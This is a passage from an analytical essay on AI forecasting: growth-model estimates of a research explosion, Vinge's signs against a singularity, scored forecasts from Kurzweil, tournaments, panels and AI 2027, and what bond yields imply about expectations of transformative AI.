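| Research effort | Growth per year | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | Roughly doubles | About 600 times |
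| AI, conservative estimate | 5 times | About 10 million times |
| AI, aggressive estimate | 25 times | About 100 trillion times |

The conservative estimate assumes that companies can no longer make their largest training runs any bigger, that algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and that the computing power available to run AI doubles each year. Multiplying 2.5 by 2 gives a fivefold increase. (Elsewhere in the paper, the low estimate for the decade is ten billion-fold instead of ten million-fold.)

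The figure of 600 comes from the standard growth equation, with λ = 0.75 for the returns to adding researchers and β = 2.4 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Making progress ten times faster immediately requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Effort then has to keep growing because ideas get harder to find. It grew by 4 per cent a year at the old pace, so at ten times the pace it has to grow by 40 per cent a year, or by a factor of 1.4¹⁰ (about 29) over ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a little over 600.

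Even the conservative estimate is some 16,000 times larger than this, but that margin for error depends on the form of the equation. If research effort rises ten million-fold in the standard equation, progress becomes about 178,000 times faster before ideas start getting harder to find. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. This could happen if extra researchers soon ran out of things to do while they waited for experiments. The same increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. That is barely above the tenfold target, even if ideas never get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear.

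The two equations give similar results for small changes in research effort. Doubling effort makes progress 1.7 times as fast in the first and 1.5 times as fast in the second, so researchers would find it hard to tell them apart from data on such changes. Nobody has ever seen research effort rise ten million-fold, so the size of the margin does not justify confidence, though the calculation is still a good reason to take the accelerated decade seriously.

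MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. They imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year. It does work worth $250,000 a year, and with running costs of $25,000 it pays for itself in under six months. But, as with Hanson's accountants, more robots would make the work cheaper. If the price of the work fell by four-fifths, the robot would earn $25,000 a year after costs and take four years to pay for itself. They recognise that the high returns would last only until the market is saturated.

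### Which problems can people see coming?

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges", developments that could make the future much better or worse, depending on how people handle them. These include AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Some of these problems are easier to foresee than others.

Some forecasts rest on physics or simple measurement, so they hold however intelligent the builders are. A drone the size of a large beetle takes up about 16 cubic centimetres. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would take up 160,000 cubic metres and fit inside a large aircraft hangar. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Governments could prepare for both dangers now, although the calculations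 do not show that anyone would build such things.

Other forecasts follow from how the growth rate changes. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one a year ahead of the other. If growth is exponential, the ratio between their economies stays constant. But if growth accelerates so that output after *t* years is e^(t²), the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's after the follower's first year, and about 150 times as large after its second. A small lead can become overwhelming even if the leader has no other advantage. This conclusion fails if the follower can copy the leader's discoveries and so move along the path faster than the leader did.

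Another of the challenges would make the future easier to predict. A government could keep AI officials loyal indefinitely by copying their values exactly. If it succeeded, outsiders who knew those values could forecast the government's aims centuries ahead, as in Bostrom's track hypothesis. Forecasters have never been able to do that for human governments, because leaders die and supporters change their minds. Superintelligence may make such a predictable future possible, which contradicts the strong unpredictability claim.

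The list also includes unknown unknowns, and nobody can say how many there are. A careful observer in 1925 could have put atomic weapons on a similar list, since H. G. Wells had described them in a 1914 novel, but would almost certainly have missed computer hacking. MacAskill and Moorhouse may likewise have left out the most important challenge, even if they are right about every one they name.

### Signs that no singularity is coming

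Vinge thought planners should use several scenarios instead of one. In his 2005 talk at USENIX, a computing conference, he advised them to watch for symptoms of each and to admit that no set of scenarios covers every surprise. Two years later he applied this advice to his own best-known prediction, the singularity. He still considered it the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he described what people would see if it wasn't going to happen.

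His explanation for the failure was that people never learn to write software good enough to use powerful hardware. Vinge listed several signs of this:

- People still create software through ordinary software engineering.
- Large projects that try to use more powerful hardware fail in increasingly spectacular ways, especially attempts at total automation.
- Demand for better chips falls because nobody can use them properly, and manufacturers slow down.
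- Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight.
- Data storage, which has a simple and regular structure, is the last kind of hardware to stop improving.

Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams". By 2040, old computer enthusiasts in retirement homes would be asking where the singularity was. He sketched three possible futures for the centuries after that: a return to the threat of nuclear war, a peaceful golden age, and a cycle of disaster and recovery. He thought the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. He could describe these futures in some detail because only humans lived in them. In the Lightspeed interview, he said that much of the talk was the background to his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*.

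Most signs of the failure Vinge described are absent in 2026. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and the leading AI companies buy as many chips as they can get. This is good evidence against that failure but much weaker evidence that a singularity is coming, because AI could write most of the world's software and then stop improving for another reason, such as a shortage of data or electricity. Surveys of firms do not yet show lasting unemployment caused by automation of higher and higher-level jobs, which Vinge gave in 1993 as one sign that a singularity was coming.

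Vinge's signs would be easier to check if he had attached numbers and dates to them, as the later scenario AI 2027 does for many of its predictions. Large software projects fail every year, so a sceptic could always find a failure spectacular enough to count. The sign about chips is more useful. If demand collapsed while engineers still knew how to make chips better, physical limits could not be the explanation, though a financial crisis might be.

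## Forecasts scored against events, and what markets imply

People have predicted dates for superintelligence since at least 1965. In recent years they have also made hundreds of smaller predictions about AI that can now be checked against events. If AI progress is making the world harder to predict, these forecasts should be becoming less accurate.

### Dates for the singularity

Von Foerster's date for an infinite population was plainly wrong, but most dated forecasts of superintelligence are harder to judge. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. However, a forecaster who gives events a 55 per cent chance should be wrong about 45 per cent of them, so this one miss is weak evidence against Good's judgement.

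Vinge gave a specific window for superintelligence, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of superintelligence "within thirty years" never fails if people renew it every year. Vinge relied mainly on the trend in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window has four years left. If superintelligence arrived in 2033, a forecast he made forty years earlier would be off by only three years.

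Ray Kurzweil made far more predictions than either of them. He has long expected human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, dates that have not yet come, but his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong then asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions independently, and they rated somewhat fewer than half as true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false. Kurzweil often expected changes too soon. He predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text to computers.

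Kurzweil was forecasting twenty years ahead for 2019 and ten years ahead for 2009. Nearly everyone does worse at longer range, so the lower score for 2019 doesn't show that technology had become harder to predict.

### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for a much larger group. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers.

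Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that then happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
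| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four events were closely related, because language models improved faster than either group expected and this raised all the scores together. The table is therefore closer to evidence of one large error than of four separate errors. If the events had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

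The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. So the participants did not underestimate every new technology.

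Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that old models had already failed by 2025, since one of the crudest, extending the current trend, was as accurate as the best human forecasts.

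The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

### Events that happen surprisingly early

The Olympiad result may make the forecasters look worse than they were, for reasons Lehmann (2025) explains in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Suppose a forecaster follows a hundred AI milestones and correctly gives each a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. By the end of 2026, five have arrived, as the forecaster expected. A critic who scores only those five will see that the forecaster thought each very unlikely to arrive so soon, and may conclude that AI is far ahead of expectations. The critic leaves out the other 95 because they may still arrive by 2040.

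Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event. Even this forecaster seemed to underestimate the probability of events when scored before all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann also examined 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 of the events still had future deadlines, but including them made events seem to happen about 1.5 percentage points more often at a given forecast probability.

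To avoid the bias, researchers can score only questions whose deadlines have passed, or ask forecasters for a separate probability for each year. The bias matters a lot for lists of famous milestones that AI has reached ahead of schedule, but less for the tournament's benchmark questions, which asked about scores on fixed dates.

### Newer panels and surveys

The most striking result to arrive earlier than forecast is in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since the summer of 2025. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes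 problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date for such a result was about 2054 in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasts with fixed dates were also too low. In August 2025 Todd, a member of the panel, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

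In spring 2026, METR's time horizon almost reached the panel's forecasts for the end of the year before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for the stricter version of the measure, in which a model must succeed on 80 per cent of tasks. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

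A different group's forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
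| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These errors run in both directions, which suggests ordinary uncertainty more than a shared misunderstanding of AI. Most participants came from the audience of AI Digest, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were likely to forecast rapid progress. Enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the good scores, though, because participants who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The large error about revenue was partly due to an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many participants also underestimated growth, assuming that revenue would grow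 two- to threefold in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold from the correct figure.

Forecasters can sometimes correct errors that run in the same direction. Todd identified two causes of the low forecasts. One was giving too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024. The other was treating a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 2 per cent and doubles every six months reaches 64 per cent after two and a half years. A forecaster who saw the first doubling and added two points every six months would predict 12 per cent. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found that later forecasts were more accurate.

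### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with enough numbers and dates for readers to check. They wrote it one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 through to an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, drawing on trends, war games and comments from experts. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

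They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. The two can easily differ. If an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in each of the next few years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that the quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85 per cent, but OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most two months.

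At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event predicted for 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions was 75 per cent, though seven of the fifteen were about computing power.

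Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who did the grading, raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent in July. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also forecast when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, assuming that AI development went as fast as technically possible.

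| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, but their 90 per cent dates are up to forty years apart. Kokotajlo's range is narrow enough that it could be proved wrong by 2030. Few outcomes would count strongly against Lifland's forecast because its range is so wide.

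Less than three months later, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before surprised the group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Even Kokotajlo's model had given a probability below 4 per cent to a speed-up of that size by November. The forecasters all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

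They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's uncertain estimate. The full model's date is also doubtful. If the model gave the speed-up too low a probability because it misrepresents how AI affects research, it may also misrepresent what happens next. The group considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

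The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August and November updates moved the group's dates earlier again. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make part of it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. The three revisions in 2026 are too few to show this, since three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

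### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 that bond markets already contain a forecast of transformative AI. Their argument uses the Ramsey rule, which economists named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg.

Here *r* is the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate, ρ (rho) is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Interest rates then rise until enough people are willing to lend.

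If impatience is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of 31 per cent. Fear of extinction should also push rates up, because saving is pointless for people who expect to die before they can spend the money. Chow and colleagues found that, across countries, long-term real rates had tended to be higher when expected growth was higher. Because those rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or disastrous, within about thirty years.

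Thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded about 1.5 per cent when the argument was made and about 2.5 per cent in 2025, both far below 31 per cent. But that comparison is fair only if traders are certain that an explosion will start immediately.

The same formula can be applied to a bond that makes one payment after thirty years, when growth is sure to be 2 per cent for the first ten years and may then jump to 30 per cent. With no chance of a jump, the yield is 3 per cent. A 10 per cent chance raises it only to 3.35 per cent, an even chance to 5.3 per cent, and certainty to 21.7 per cent. A small chance of a jump has little effect because people would be about 400 times richer after twenty years of explosive growth, so the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Nearly all of the bond's present value therefore comes from the possibility that growth stays normal,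 and a 10 per cent chance of a jump removes only about a tenth of that value.

In this example, a rise of one percentage point in long-term rates, like the one between early 2023 and 2025, corresponds to a 26 per cent chance of a jump. That is not a good estimate of what traders believed, because government borrowing and central bank policy also move these rates. Low rates are good evidence that traders did not think explosive growth was nearly certain, but traders could still have given it a one in ten chance.

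In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, though they should have risen if the releases had made traders expect faster growth. In a simple version of the standard model, this means traders lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, less likely. However, there were few major releases, and other news affects yields over several weeks. A release also moves prices only to the extent that it differs from what traders expected, so yields could fall after an impressive model if traders had hoped for a better one.

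These tests also rely on the kind of model that might fail after a singularity. The Ramsey rule is usually applied as if the economy were a single household that will receive all the gains from growth. Suppose output is about to grow by 30 per cent a year, but most workers expect their own consumption to shrink by 10 per cent a year because machines will take their jobs. For those workers, the rule gives an interest rate of minus 9 per cent. They would accept a loss on their savings to have something to live on later, and their saving could hold interest rates down just before an explosion. Bonds are even less informative if traders think that AI might make money useless or that governments might not repay their debts.

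Chow and colleagues could reply that the test concerns how people save and borrow today, before any explosion. That is fair if traders expect property to remain secure and the gains to be widely shared. A low interest rate is therefore better evidence against that kind of explosion than against one that would change who owns the economy. For a similar reason, someone who thinks the market is mistaken and bets on rising rates makes useful money only if other traders come to agree well before the explosion.

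### What would count as a breakdown

To show that forecasting is breaking down, researchers would need to find that errors at a fixed horizon are growing, or that outcomes fall outside forecasters' intervals more often than the forecasters said they would. A few wrong forecasts about milestones aren't enough to show this.

To measure the first, they could ask similar questions every January about the following December and compare the errors from year to year. But if AI progress doubles in speed, one year contains as much change as two years used to. Errors in one-year forecasts might then grow to the size of the old two-year errors even if forecasters understood AI as well as ever. This would still be a problem for a government that plans a year ahead, though more frequent updates would help. A larger increase would suggest that the forecasters' models had become worse.

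The second measurement checks whether forecasters know how uncertain they are. If someone gives 90 per cent intervals for twenty independent quantities, about two results should fall outside. Well-calibrated intervals would produce five or more misses only 4 per cent of the time, so that many would suggest the intervals are too narrow. But AI questions are seldom independent, and one unexpectedly good training method could cause five misses at once. Wide intervals alone are not a failure. In the model of Li and colleagues, even an observer who knows every parameter can't date an explosion precisely.

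Nobody appears to have made either measurement for AI over several years with comparable questions. The AI Digest forecasts from around the start of 2025 were much better than the tournament's poor AI forecasts from 2022, but this doesn't establish that forecasting has improved, because the AI Digest group consisted of different people and looked only a year ahead. The panel's FrontierMath forecasts were then badly wrong again.

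The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest record of forecasts made at a constant horizon. It has graded 69 predictions that it made between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Even this record is too short to reveal a moderate change in accuracy. If about half of predictions were hits, chance alone would often make the hit rates of two groups of 34 differ by 12 percentage points, so the rate would have to fall by about 24 points from one group to the next before the change stood out. The predictions may also have become easier or harder, and the grades don't measure how confident the forecaster was.

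*The knowability of the future* examines about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in twelve fields, over periods from hours to years, and finds them highly calibrated: events the markets gave a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the researchers also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration may not extend to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that such forecasts look many years ahead and that people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

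AI might also improve forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs trailed by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If the programs keep improving, they could revise thousands of forecasts a day. That would help most where forecasts fail because their data are old, and less in predicting minds far more capable than the programs themselves.

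The largest recent forecasting errors were about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn. Forecasts about the rest of society have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, so people who had badly misjudged AI in mathematics could still be right about the economy. The old economic models have not yet had a hard test, though, because a forecast of little change is right every year until a large change happens. Some forecasts about work will be easy to score. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert expects the share of inexperienced people among new hires at fifteen large technology companies to stay close to its present low level in 2026, 2030 and 2040.
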